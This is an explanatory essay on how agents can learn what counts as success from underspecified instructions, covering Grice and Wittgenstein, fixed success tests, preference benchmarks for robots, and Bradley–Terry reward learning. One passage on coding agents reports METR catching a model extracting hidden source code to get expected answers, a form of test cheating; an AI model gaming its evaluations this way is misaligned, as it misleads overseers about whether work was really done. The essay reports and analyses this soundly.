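# Learning What Counts as Success When an Instruction Leaves the Goal Unsaid

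## What "place the cup on the table" leaves unsaid

"Place the cup on the table" is an underspecified instruction because several outcomes satisfy the words, but the speaker would accept only some of them. Most everyday requests are like this, and they rarely cause trouble between people. They cause more trouble for robots and other artificial agents, which can achieve *literal completion*, doing what the words say, and still leave the person dissatisfied. Researchers try to give an agent a measure of success that matches what the person wanted. People can seldom write that measure down in full, so researchers often derive it from human feedback: judgements that one attempt was better than another, corrections, and answers to questions.

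Suppose a person working on a laptop at the long side of a table tells a robot holding a cup of coffee to "place the cup on the table." The person intends to drink the coffee now. The robot could put the cup in the far left corner, out of reach (spot A); to the right of the laptop, a comfortable distance from the person's right hand (B); by the front edge, where a sleeve might catch it (C); or a few centimetres from the keyboard, where a spill would ruin the laptop (D). The cup would be on the table in all four cases, but the person wants B.

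### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

Philosophers of language distinguish several things that people ordinarily call "unclear". A word is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. "Cup" can mean a drinking vessel or a trophy, and a robot in a sports club might fetch the wrong one. A word is vague when it has borderline cases. If the person had said "near me", a cup 20 cm from their hand would qualify and a cup in the next room would not, but there may be no fact about whether a cup 50 cm away qualifies.

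In underspecification, every word has a clear meaning and clearly applies, but the speaker has left out something that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) illustrates this with an order for filet mignon, which does not specify whether the meat should come cooked or raw. A diner who gets it raw will protest that this is not what they meant, and a customer at the butcher's will not, yet "filet mignon" means the same thing in both places.

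Ambiguity and vagueness also have different remedies. A speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which sense they meant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on vagueness points out, they cannot settle a borderline case that way, because nobody can make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. Somebody has to draw a line instead. Neither remedy helps with the cup, because A, B, C and D are all definitely on the table in the only sense anyone would consider. The robot needs more information about what the person wants.

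### Why speakers leave things out

The philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gives the classic account of how listeners cope. Grice treated conversation as a joint activity in which each party expects the other's contributions to suit the shared purpose at that stage. He called this expectation the Cooperative Principle. Two of the maxims he placed under it concern quantity, and they are to give as much information as the purpose requires and to give no more. He saw the same expectations in physical help. Someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects the helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

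A listener who assumes the speaker is cooperating can infer much that the speaker never said. According to Grice, the listener draws on the conventional meaning of the words, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both parties have all of this available. The robot might reason that the person named no spot for the cup, and that a cooperative speaker would have named one if the right spot were hard to guess. Both can see the laptop and know that the person is working and has asked for coffee. The robot could then conclude that the person expects it to pick an ordinary, convenient place for a drink.

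Grice wrote his maxims for the exchange of information and noted that the scheme would need to be broader to cover directing other people's actions. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) tried something like this in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, using agents built on the language model GPT-4. The agents helped a person reach goals in a simple grid world of doors, keys and gems, where some instructions were ambiguous or incomplete. Agents given Grice's maxims as explicit norms collaborated better than agents without them.

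Grice described two limits on this kind of inference. First, a speaker can cancel it. Someone who says "place the cup on the table, anywhere, I'm not drinking it yet" withdraws the suggestion that the cup should be within reach, without contradicting themselves. Second, the inference may not settle on a single answer. Grice held that when several suppositions would each make sense of a remark, the speaker conveys an open-ended "this or that or the other". The robot's reasoning counts heavily against A and D but gives no grounds for choosing B over a spot three centimetres to its left.

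In *HandMeThat*, a set of simulated household tasks, Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum (2023) say that people underspecify requests to a robot because they assume it knows their goal and because they give up some accuracy to save effort in speaking. In their example, a person takes fruit from the fridge, puts it on the counter and asks for "that one on the table", and a helper who has watched will bring the knife.

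### Wishes the speaker never formed

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives reasons to doubt that the speaker has a complete wish in mind and states only part of it. In a note to section 70, someone asks Wittgenstein to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects that they did not mean that sort of game. The objection is fair even if the speaker never thought of dice when giving the order. In the same way, the person at the laptop can truthfully say "I didn't mean there" about spot D without having considered D, or any distance from the keyboard, before the cup arrived.

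Anyone teaching an agent who asks the person beforehand for a full list of requirements will therefore miss some, however honest and careful the person is. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the limits of natural language for programming, call a similar case "latent preferences", in which the speaker starts with no conscious preference and discovers through feedback that they do care. They distinguish it from clear intention, where the speaker has an outcome in mind and relies on shared knowledge to convey it, and from delegation, where the speaker adopts the listener's judgement, though not every choice would be acceptable.

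In section 88 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein argues that an inexact instruction such as "Stand roughly here" can work perfectly. Drawing a chalk line around the spot would not make it fully exact, because the line has a breadth and nobody has said what counts as overstepping it. How much exactness an instruction needs depends on its goal. A joiner does not need a table's width to the nearest thousandth of an inch, and someone who wants a cup placed on the table does not need to give coordinates.

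In *Literal meaning* (1978) and later work, John Searle argued that even a fully literal sentence has definite conditions of success only given background assumptions that it does not state. *The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) collects his examples. A customer who orders steak and fried potatoes assumes that the steak will not arrive encased in concrete, and that the waiter will not stuff it into the customer's pockets. "Cut" has the same meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", but somebody who stabs the lawn with a knife, or runs over the cake with a mower, has failed to obey. According to Recanati, the examples show that these assumptions are indefinitely many, that changing them changes what counts as success, and that nobody can put them into the sentence without relying on further ones. If the person adds "within my reach", the robot must still assume that this means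 reach while seated, with the cup upright and the coffee in it.

People won't spell out every assumption when they ask for a cup to be placed on a table, but philosophers disagree about whether a speaker could do so even in principle. Searle had earlier defended the principle that speakers can say whatever they can mean, and he maintained that the background assumptions don't undermine it. Recanati finds the principle, on its natural reading, incompatible with those assumptions. Jerrold Katz, whom Recanati quotes, held that a fully explicit sentence is always available and that people rely on context only to avoid its length.

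Wittgenstein's reply to the regress is more useful to a designer. He says in section 87 that an explanation has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, but not every one that somebody could imagine. How much a person must spell out therefore depends on how much background the listener shares. Robots have traditionally shared little of it. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) notes that people often specify tasks in less detail than robots require, so a robot that follows the specification as given behaves in ways nobody wanted.

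Language models have partly changed this. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) gave three models from 2025 written instructions for building with coloured blocks. Some instructions omitted the colour or number of blocks, and the natural guess was that the new stack should match the previous one. With a speaker for whom that guess was always right, GPT 5.1 made it in 98% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 88.8%, with no examples to learn from. A second speaker omitted details carelessly, and the guess was wrong for eight of that speaker's twelve incomplete instructions. Claude still made the guess just as often, while GPT dropped to 79% and Gemini to 70%, in a pattern that looked like random guessing. A text game with a single convention is very different from a kitchen, but the result suggests that a model can apply the common default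 and still be poor at learning how a particular speaker departs from it.

### What everyone wants, what this person wants, what the occasion calls for

An agent needs different kinds of evidence to work out the unstated parts of the cup request. Nearly everyone wants the cup upright, the coffee still in it and the base well clear of the edge, so an agent can apply that knowledge at any table. Other preferences are specific to the person, who may be left-handed, or may once have lost a laptop to a spill and want drinks farther away than most people do. The agent has to learn these preferences from the person because general knowledge doesn't reveal them.

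What counts as success also depends on the occasion. If the same person were clearing a space to work and had no interest in the coffee, A would do very well. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for robots that adapt to personal preferences, includes a task in which the robot must put a white mug on the left plate. In one version, the robot receives an explicit preference for picking the mug up by the handle. In another, it learns only that the mug has just come out of the microwave and that the body is too hot to touch. The right grasp is the same, but the robot has to infer it from the situation. According to the benchmark's documentation, success here does not show that a robot can recover an individual's unobserved history of preferences.

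The *context* is the set of facts about the person, the scene and the purpose that determine which outcome the person wants. In any context, there will also be details about which the person has no preference. Wagner and colleagues call this indifferent underspecification, and variation in these details is harmless. For example, the person probably does not care which way the pattern on the cup faces, so an agent that asked about it or tried to learn it would waste time.

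### The vocabulary and the numbers

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one outcome or attempt above another in a given context, such as B above D when drinking beside an open laptop. A *correction* is a change the person makes, or asks for, in what the agent did or was about to do, such as sliding the cup from D to B. A *feature* is a measurable property of an attempt, such as the distance between the cup and the laptop. A *reward model* is a function, learned from human judgements, that scores an attempt given the instruction and the context. In its simplest form, it scores where the cup ended up by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, that the agent uses to choose its actions, such as how to move the arm.

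A person could give a more precise order instead of having the learner work out a score. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compared these two approaches in simulations where a speaker teaches a learner to gather mushrooms. The speaker could either name a mushroom to pick, which gives part of a policy, or say how much a feature such as a colour is worth, which gives part of the reward. Naming a mushroom worked better when the learner had one supervised choice to make, but describing features worked better when it would go on to make many choices alone. "Put it 95 cm along and 30 cm in", like naming a mushroom, specifies an action, and it becomes useless if somebody moves the laptop.

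The table in the example is 120 cm wide and 80 cm deep. Positions are written as (distance to the right, distance away from the person), in centimetres from the near left corner as the seated person sees it. The person's right hand rests at (80, 0). The laptop covers the rectangle from 40 to 70 across and from 20 to 45 deep. Three features describe each placement, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the cup is within 45 cm of the hand, within 8 cm of an edge of the table, and within 15 cm of the laptop.

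| Spot | Position | To the hand (cm) | To the nearest edge (cm) | To the laptop (cm) | Features (hand, edge, laptop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (15, 65) | 92 | 15 | 32 | (0, 0, 0) |
| B | (95, 30) | 34 | 25 | 25 | (1, 0, 0) |
| C | (105, 5) | 25 | 5 | 38 | (1, 1, 0) |
| D | (78, 30) | 30 | 30 | 8 | (1, 0, 1) |

Each rejected spot differs from B in exactly one feature: A in reach, C in the edge, and D in the laptop. The cut-offs are stipulations. Nobody's idea of "within reach" stops at 45 cm, but as Wittgenstein remarks in section 69, people can draw a boundary for a special purpose where none existed before. The features also leave out everything else about the result, so a cup lying on its side at B in a pool of coffee still scores (1, 0, 0).

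Wagner and colleagues offer a way to express how much the speaker left out. They divide the constraints on a task into explicit ones, which the speaker stated, and implicit ones, which the speaker expects the listener to respect and whose violation counts as failure. If M is the set of possible outcomes, the acceptable ones are

{ y in M : y satisfies every explicit and every implicit constraint }.

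Literal completion requires meeting only the explicit constraints. Here M can be the part of the tabletop not covered by the laptop, 8,850 square centimetres, where every point satisfies "on the table". Suppose the person would accept any spot with the same three features as B. Those spots cover about 890 square centimetres, a tenth of the free surface. If all positions are equally likely, Wagner and colleagues' measure of how demanding a task is equals the logarithm of the free area divided by the acceptable area, about 3.3 bits. A robot that put the cup down at random on the free part of the table would always obey the instruction but would satisfy the person only about one time in ten.

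## Writing a fixed test of success and finding where it fails

One way to tell an agent what success means is to write a *fixed success test*, a rule set in advance that marks each attempt as passed or failed and stays the same in every context. Such a test can give a false pass, when an attempt meets the rule but the person would reject the result, or a false fail, when an attempt breaks the rule but the person would be happy with the result. Both errors turn up quickly in the cup example.

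### Patching the test for the cup

For "place the cup on the table", a designer might start with on(cup, table). A simulator could check whether the two objects touch and the cup is above the table. Spots A, B, C and D all pass, but three of those passes are false. A cup on a coaster is a false fail, because many people would want it there but it touches the coaster instead of the table.

Suppose the designer makes an exception for coasters and then requires the cup to be within reach, defined as within 45 cm of the person's right hand. A now fails, as it should, but C and D still pass. The patch also creates a false fail. If the person is left-handed and their left hand rests at (30, 0), a natural place for the cup is on the other side of the laptop, at (15, 30). That spot is 34 cm from the left hand but 72 cm from the right, so it fails.

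The next patch requires the cup to be more than 8 cm from every edge. C now fails because it is only 5 cm from the front edge, so D is the only remaining false pass. But if the right-hand end of the table is against a wall, a cup at (115, 20) cannot fall off that end and is within easy reach, 40 cm from the person's hand, yet it fails because it is 5 cm from that edge.

Finally, the designer requires more than 15 cm between the cup and the laptop. D fails and B passes, so the test is right about all four spots. But it also fails a sealed travel mug at D, which would do no harm there. Changing who is in the chair produces a false pass. Suppose the coffee is very hot, and the adult has stood up and put a toddler in the seat, with one of the toddler's hands where the adult's hand was. A cup at B passes, even though the toddler can grab it. The adult now wants the cup at A, 92 cm away, but A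 fails.

The table shows how each patch performs in the original situation, with the adult drinking beside the laptop. The last two columns refer to the part of the tabletop that the laptop does not cover.

| Rule added | Spots that pass | Free surface that passes | Share of the passing surface that the person accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| on(cup, table) | A, B, C, D | 100% | 10% |
| within 45 cm of the right hand | B, C, D | 30% | 34% |
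| more than 8 cm from every edge | B, D | 20% | 49% |
| more than 15 cm from the laptop | B | 10% | 100% |

The patches clearly help. The final 100% is flattering, though, because the example uses the same three cut-offs to define what the person accepts.

### Why patching need not end

The designer can account for the toddler by adding a rule that if a child is in the chair, the cup must be more than 60 cm from the child's hand. A then passes and B fails. But a beaker of cold water also fails at B, even if the adult put it there for the toddler to drink. So the designer limits the rule to hot drinks. Now a cup of coffee at (100, 65) passes because it is 68 cm from the hand, even though it is on a tablecloth that the toddler can pull. Hot tea in a flask with the lid screwed down fails at B, although it would be safe there.

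Better thresholds would not solve this. Write T(y) for the test's verdict on an outcome y, and ok(y, c) for whether the person accepts y in context c. The test is adequate for a set of contexts if

T(y) = ok(y, c) for every outcome y and every context c in the set.

Spot B is acceptable when the adult is drinking and unacceptable when the toddler is in the chair and there is hot coffee around. T(B) has only one value, so it must be wrong in one of the two contexts. The same is true of any outcome that is good in one context and bad in another. If the toddler is there one time in ten, a test that passes B is wrong about it a tenth of the time, and a test that fails B is wrong nine-tenths of the time. The designer might still reasonably choose to fail B, because wrongly passing it may scald a child, while wrongly failing it leaves an adult stretching for a drink.

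To do better, the designer has to replace the 45 cm threshold with a function r(c) of the context. In the toddler's case, even the direction of the inequality changes, from "at most" to "at least". The rule is then no longer fixed in the sense used here, and somebody has to work out what r is. Ten yes-or-no facts about a scene give 1,024 combinations, and there is no reason to think ten are enough. Recanati found the same pattern in literal meaning, where every clause a speaker added relied on further assumptions.

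A competent programmer would write far fewer than 1,024 rules, since most of those combinations call for the same threshold. The harder part is knowing which facts matter and how they interact, which designers often learn only after something has gone wrong.

### What fixed tests are good for

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) complained in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* that many robotics papers reported a success rate without defining success. In an example from their own work, three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate over the table, and then put the cup down so that it tipped over. Two judged the attempt a failure and the third judged it a success.

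Their remedy was to write detailed criteria before the trials. The criterion "The robot poured the ice into the sink" leaves room for that disagreement, so they preferred one that also required the robot to pick up the cup, pour out all the ice and return the cup to the table without tipping it over. They advised having the behaviour's designer write the criteria and someone else apply them, because a second person is more likely to notice gaps. This is good advice even for designers who plan to replace the test with a learned one.

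They also recommended breaking success into smaller questions. In one experiment, two robot arms had to pick up spatulas, flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. One policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts (17%), but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, and it usually failed when lifting the pancake afterwards. Knowing which steps succeeded and which failed is much more useful to a developer than the overall success rate alone.

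Keeping the criteria and conditions constant also lets researchers notice when something has changed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy from the same starting positions before and after somebody reorganised the laboratory. It succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts before and none of 8 after. If the judges had applied their own standards each day, the researchers would have found it harder to tell whether the robot or the judging was responsible. For the same reason, laboratories that share a written test can compare their systems without sharing a panel of judges.

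When a computer can check the rule, each extra trial takes very little human time. Developers can also use the check as a reward during training, as DeepMind has done with scripted rewards for some of its agents. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest writing such rules in Signal Temporal Logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. In a task where a robot pushed a bowl, they wanted the gripper to stay clear of the table. Their rule required the gripper's height to be above 0.25 whenever the contact sensor read above 100.

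A rule of this kind also yields a margin, which is positive when the attempt satisfies the rule and negative when it does not. If several conditions must all hold, the margin is that of the worst one. In the cup example, using only final positions, the margin is

the smallest of (45 − distance to hand), (distance to edge − 8) and (distance to laptop − 15).

B scores 10 cm, C −3 cm, D −7 cm and A −47 cm, so A is by far the worst failure by this measure. The person might well think D is worse, since a cup at A means getting up to fetch it, while a cup at D could destroy the laptop. The margin measures distance from a cut-off, which is a poor guide to how much the person minds.

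That matters less for a hard safety limit. If the robot should put a cup neither 3 cm nor 6 cm from the edge, nobody needs to know exactly how much worse 3 cm is. Engineers can inspect a limit before the robot moves and choose a cautious value, and false fails do little harm as long as the robot has other options. For example, raising the edge threshold from 8 to 12 cm shrinks the region that passes from about 890 to 680 square centimetres, which is still slightly larger than a sheet of A4 paper and leaves plenty of room for a cup.

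A fixed test is therefore enough when the contexts the agent will meet don't change the verdict, or change it only rarely and harmlessly. A machine that puts the same cup on the same tray all day may need nothing more. Fixed tests also suit requirements that hold for nearly everyone, such as keeping the coffee in the cup. They are weakest on preferences that depend on the person and the moment, such as those that make B the right spot here.

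### When robots complete the task and ignore the preference

Success rates alone can hide this weakness. *LIBERO-PeRM* uses simulated household tasks and scores task completion and satisfaction separately. Each of its 312 tasks combines an instruction, a scene and a goal with a preference condition, which can be "no preference". The developers wrote 37 preferences. Eight concern motion, such as moving faster or keeping away from the stove. Fourteen concern skill, such as picking up a mug by its handle or pushing an object instead of lifting it. The other 15 describe the user, who might prefer red objects or want kitchenware in the middle drawer.

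The success rate is the share of attempts that reach the task's goal. For satisfaction, each attempt n receives a label dₙ of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1. With sₙ equal to 1 if the attempt completed the task and 0 if it did not, the satisfaction score over N attempts is

(1/N) Σ sₙ dₙ.

An attempt that follows the preference but fails the task scores 0. Suppose a robot makes four attempts. Three complete the task and get labels of 1, ¼ and 0, and the fourth follows the preference perfectly but drops the mug. The success rate is 75% and satisfaction is about 31%.

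Software measures motion preferences from the robot's path and user preferences from which objects it handled. For skill preferences, the software checks key points in the movement, and a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, inspects pictures of the attempt. People reviewed samples of the training demonstrations and their labels, and at first disagreed about 11.8% of them.

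The developers tested six vision-language-action policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. None was trained on these preferences, but every prompt stated the preference next to the task. The results are percentages, with success rate first and satisfaction second.

| Policy | No preference (success only) | Motion | Skill | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
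| π0.5 | 97.6 | 97.5 / 24.4 | 100.0 / 25.0 | 19.1 / 19.1 |
| π0-fast | 86.9 | 80.0 / 27.6 | 73.1 / 18.3 | 17.7 / 17.7 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 88.3 | 90.0 / 20.7 | 76.9 / 11.5 | 9.8 / 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2 | 70.0 / 7.3 | 64.1 / 3.2 | 3.9 / 3.9 |
| UniVLA | 80.8 | 90.0 / 10.2 | 71.8 / 3.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 60.0 | 16.7 / 4.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The policy π0.5 completed every skill task and nearly every motion task, but its successful attempts earned an average label of a quarter. The developers conclude that it did the tasks while ignoring the preferences. In the last column the two figures are identical, because a user's profile changes which object or destination is correct, and a robot that chooses the wrong one also fails the task. From π0.5's success rates alone, a reader would have noticed the problem with user profiles but thought that motion and skill were solved.

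Fine-tuning π0.5 on demonstrations that followed the preferences raised its overall satisfaction to 82.5% and its success rate to 85.0% in familiar scenes. When the developers kept the same tasks and preferences but changed the layout of the scene, satisfaction fell to 28.4% and success to 37.5%. Much of what the policy had learned evidently depended on where things were. For a fixed number of demonstrations, showing more layouts worked better than showing more examples of each. Including demonstrations of the same scenes with no preference also helped.

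The fine-tuned policy also struggled when the prompt only hinted at the preference, as with the mug fresh from the microwave, scoring 42.6% on satisfaction. A version trained on both preference demonstrations and ordinary ones scored 70.1% on these prompts, but its success rate on motion tasks was 66.9%, compared with 90.0% for the version trained on preference demonstrations alone.

The policy also had trouble with conflicting preferences. When the developers gave it two incompatible preferences, it completed 66.0% of the tasks and scored 47.8% on satisfaction, even though the scoring counted only the better-satisfied preference. When a preference was incompatible with the task itself, the policy did the task in 33.3% of trials, followed the preference in 29.2% and did neither in 37.5%. The benchmark gives the task priority, but a real user might want the robot to stop and ask, which the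 benchmark does not test.

The developers included only preferences that people can put into words, that software can score, and that leave the task's goal unchanged. They excluded preferences that depended on a subjective judgement they could not tie to an observable result. Each satisfaction score is therefore another fixed test. The score for "Keep away from the stove" uses the distance from the stove, just as the patched cup test uses the distance from the laptop.

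This makes the untrained policies' results more worrying, since they did badly even when the prompt told them the preference, whereas the person at the table never mentioned the laptop. Adding a preference that applies to roughly five tasks to the benchmark takes only about 20 minutes of manual work, but somebody has to know what the preference is first.

### Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would reject

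A similar comparison in software engineering uses real human judgements. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues from open-source software projects. As Epoch AI explains, a model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch. The benchmark then runs one set of tests to check that the patch fixes the problem and another to check that whatever worked before still works.

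A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, apply a broader standard. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked at 18 tasks from two large repositories. It found that AI agents often wrote code that worked correctly but that nobody could use as it was, because of poor formatting, missing tests or other quality problems. In a larger follow-up study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches by AI agents, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

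The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their judgements. To estimate that inconsistency, METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. After this adjustment, the approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate.

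Some rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the code, and some did not properly fix the problem, even though they had passed tests written to check that. False fails seem to have been much rarer. METR had maintainers look at failed patches for 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of them.

That is a small sample from a benchmark that people had already screened for unfair tests. OpenAI points out that programmers usually write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can unfairly reject a different solution that works just as well. A robot would have the same problem if a designer recorded where one person put the cup and then counted every placement more than 2 cm away as a failure.

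The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches that their own projects had once accepted, yet on average they rated these patches as 90% of the way to being ready. They seem to have broadly agreed with the earlier decisions about quality and differed over the last details. Human approval is a noisy guide to what maintainers want, but it is a better guide than the tests.

METR's figures describe agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, the most recent being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's *Notes* listed no repeat of the study with newer models as of late November 2026. The agents also had only one attempt at each problem, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could close much of the gap and does not present it as a limit on what the models can do.

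More recent evidence suggests that the difference between checkable work and work that needs judgement persists in some areas. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some capabilities but were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

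More capable agents can also pass a test without doing the work. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR found so much cheating that the result depended heavily on how it counted the cheating. Replacing the test with a learned score does not remove this risk, because agents can exploit a learned score too.

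Test writers have responded by putting more of the maintainers' judgement into the test. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition in which maintainers turned their own review standards into explicit criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", and a patch that misses any of them scores zero. The rest, such as readability, add weighted points. A cup test in this style could make the edge and the laptop blockers and award points for reach. C and D would then score zero, A would get some points and B would get full marks, which matches the person's view much better than the margins did. Cognition says that each task took more than 40 hours to prepare. Each one tests a single problem in a single codebase, where the context doesn't change, but the criteria for the cup would be wrong as soon as the toddler sat down at the table.

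## Learning a measure of success from comparisons

People who cannot write down what makes a good place for a cup can usually say that place B is better than place D. In a *comparison*, a person looks at two attempts at the same instruction in the same context and says which is better, overall or in a named respect. With enough comparisons, a learning algorithm can fit a reward model that also scores attempts nobody has judged. The designer no longer has to write a rule for success, but still has to decide which features the model can use and which pairs of attempts people see.

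### Why comparing is easier than stating the rule

Stating the rule would require the person at the laptop to foresee cases like the travel mug and the toddler, and to say how far they would stretch to keep coffee away from the keyboard. They can compare B with D just by looking, even if they don't know why they prefer B. Both placements involve the same table, laptop and thirsty person, so nearly all of Searle's background assumptions apply equally to both, and the person doesn't have to mention them.

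Comparisons also spare people from having to demonstrate the task or score attempts at it. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, pointed out that people struggle to demonstrate the motion of a many-jointed robot arm, or to say what numerical reward a movement should get. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. For example, someone who scores the first cup nine out of ten has little room left to score a far better placement.

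The drawback is that a choice between two attempts conveys at most one bit of information. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık warns that a robot may need many more interactions to learn from comparisons than from demonstrations.

### From odds to scores

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the model predicts a probability. Let x stand for the instruction and the context together, and write P(y ≻ z | x) for the probability that the person prefers attempt y to attempt z. The odds of y against z are

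O(y, z) = P(y ≻ z | x) / P(z ≻ y | x).

The *Bradley–Terry model* follows from one assumption about these odds. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this derivation to a 1955 paper by Good. The assumption is that odds multiply along a chain:

O(y, z) × O(z, v) = O(y, v).

If the person favours B over A by 3 to 1, and A over C by 2 to 1, they should favour B over C by 6 to 1. Now choose any attempt r as a reference and define the score of y as s(x, y) = log O(y, r), using natural logarithms. Because O(r, z) is 1 divided by O(z, r), the assumption gives

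log O(y, z) = log O(y, r) + log O(r, z) = s(x, y) − s(x, z).

The two probabilities add up to 1, so

P(y ≻ z | x) = σ(s(x, y) − s(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a larger difference pushes the probability towards 0 or 1.

Another approach is to assume that the person senses the quality of each attempt with some random error and picks whichever seems better. Normally distributed errors give the Thurstone–Mosteller model, while errors from a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values, give the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data almost equally well. Zermelo published the Bradley–Terry formula in 1928 for rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

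In the cup example, x is "place the cup on the table" together with an adult who is drinking beside an open laptop. Suppose the person's weights are 1 for being within reach of the hand, −2 for being near an edge and −2 for being near the laptop. Multiplying by the features gives these scores:

- A: 0
- B: 1
- C: 1 − 2 = −1
- D: 1 − 2 = −1

The model predicts that the person prefers B to A with probability σ(1) = 0.73, and B to C, or B to D, with probability σ(2) = 0.88. It also predicts that they prefer A to D with probability 0.73, although the fixed test's margin put A far below D.

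The chain assumption can fail. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a test in which the log odds around any loop of comparisons must add up to zero. Here, B over A contributes 1, A over D contributes 1 and D over B contributes −2, so the loop passes. If someone usually prefers B to A, A to D and D to B, their answers would fail the test, and no set of scores could represent them.

Passing the test does not prove that the scores capture what the person cares about. People may notice only part of what matters and otherwise fall back on a habit, such as choosing whatever looks familiar. A Bradley–Terry model can fit a consistent habit perfectly. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, its scores can then reverse the ranking people would give after proper thought.

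### Fitting the weights

Training looks for weights that make the observed answers probable. If y⁺ is the attempt the person chose and y⁻ the one they rejected, the loss is

L(w) = −Σ log σ(s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)),

with one term for each comparison. With the weights above, a person who picks B over D adds 0.13 to the loss, and one who picks D over B adds 2.13. The algorithm reduces the loss by changing the weights a little after each answer. When the score is a weighted sum of features φ, the change is

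step size × (1 − p) × (φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻)),

where p is the probability that the model had given to the person's actual answer. An expected answer therefore changes little and a surprising one changes more.

Suppose the robot starts with all three weights at zero, so it gives every placement the same score and every answer a probability of one half. The person says "B over D". The features of B minus those of D are (1, 0, 0) − (1, 0, 1) = (0, 0, −1). With a step size of 1, the change is 0.5 × (0, 0, −1), so the laptop weight moves to −0.5 and the other two stay at zero. The model now gives B over D a probability of 0.62. If the person repeats the answer, the laptop weight moves to −0.88, and after a third time it moves to −1.17.

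If the person instead follows the first answer with "B over A" and "B over C", the weights become (0.5, −0.5, −0.5), and B has the highest score after only three answers. Learning was easy because each of those pairs differed in a single feature. A and C differ in two, because C is within reach but near the edge. If the person now says "A over C", the algorithm lowers both weights by 0.5, giving (0, −1, −0.5). The person objected only to C being near the edge, but the answer did not show that. More answers would correct this error, as would asking the person which feature decided their choice.

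The weights settle at finite values only if people are somewhat inconsistent. If the person chose B over D every time, a more negative laptop weight would always fit slightly better, and the estimate would fall without limit. If they chose B in 88 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting weight would be −log(88/12), or about −1.99. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the general point that noisy answers reveal how much better one attempt is than another, while noiseless answers reveal only the order. The model treats inconsistent choices as a sign of weak preference, so it will underestimate the strength of a careless person's preferences.

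Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, no answer has a probability above 95%, however obvious the choice, and a single mistake distorts the weights less. They also let people call two attempts equal, which counted as half a vote for each. Finally, they penalised large weights.

Their reward model was a neural network, which does not need hand-written features. The loss is the same, but the network computes s(x, y) from a recording of the attempt. In the cup example, it would also receive the instruction and a description or image of the scene.

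### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 10 to every score in the example gives A 10, B 11, C 9 and D 9, and leaves every probability unchanged. In the derivation, this freedom to add a constant appeared as the choice of the reference r. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) removes it by requiring the scores to add up to zero, which is only a convention. For models that answer written prompts, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the constant can differ between prompts, and that the loss does not directly show whether any answer is good in absolute terms.

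This matters if the table is so cluttered that only C and D are free. The model scores them as equally good, but we can't tell from the scores whether the person would accept either one or would want the robot to keep holding the cup. One remedy is to include "keep holding the cup" among the attempts that people compare, so that it gets a score on the same scale.

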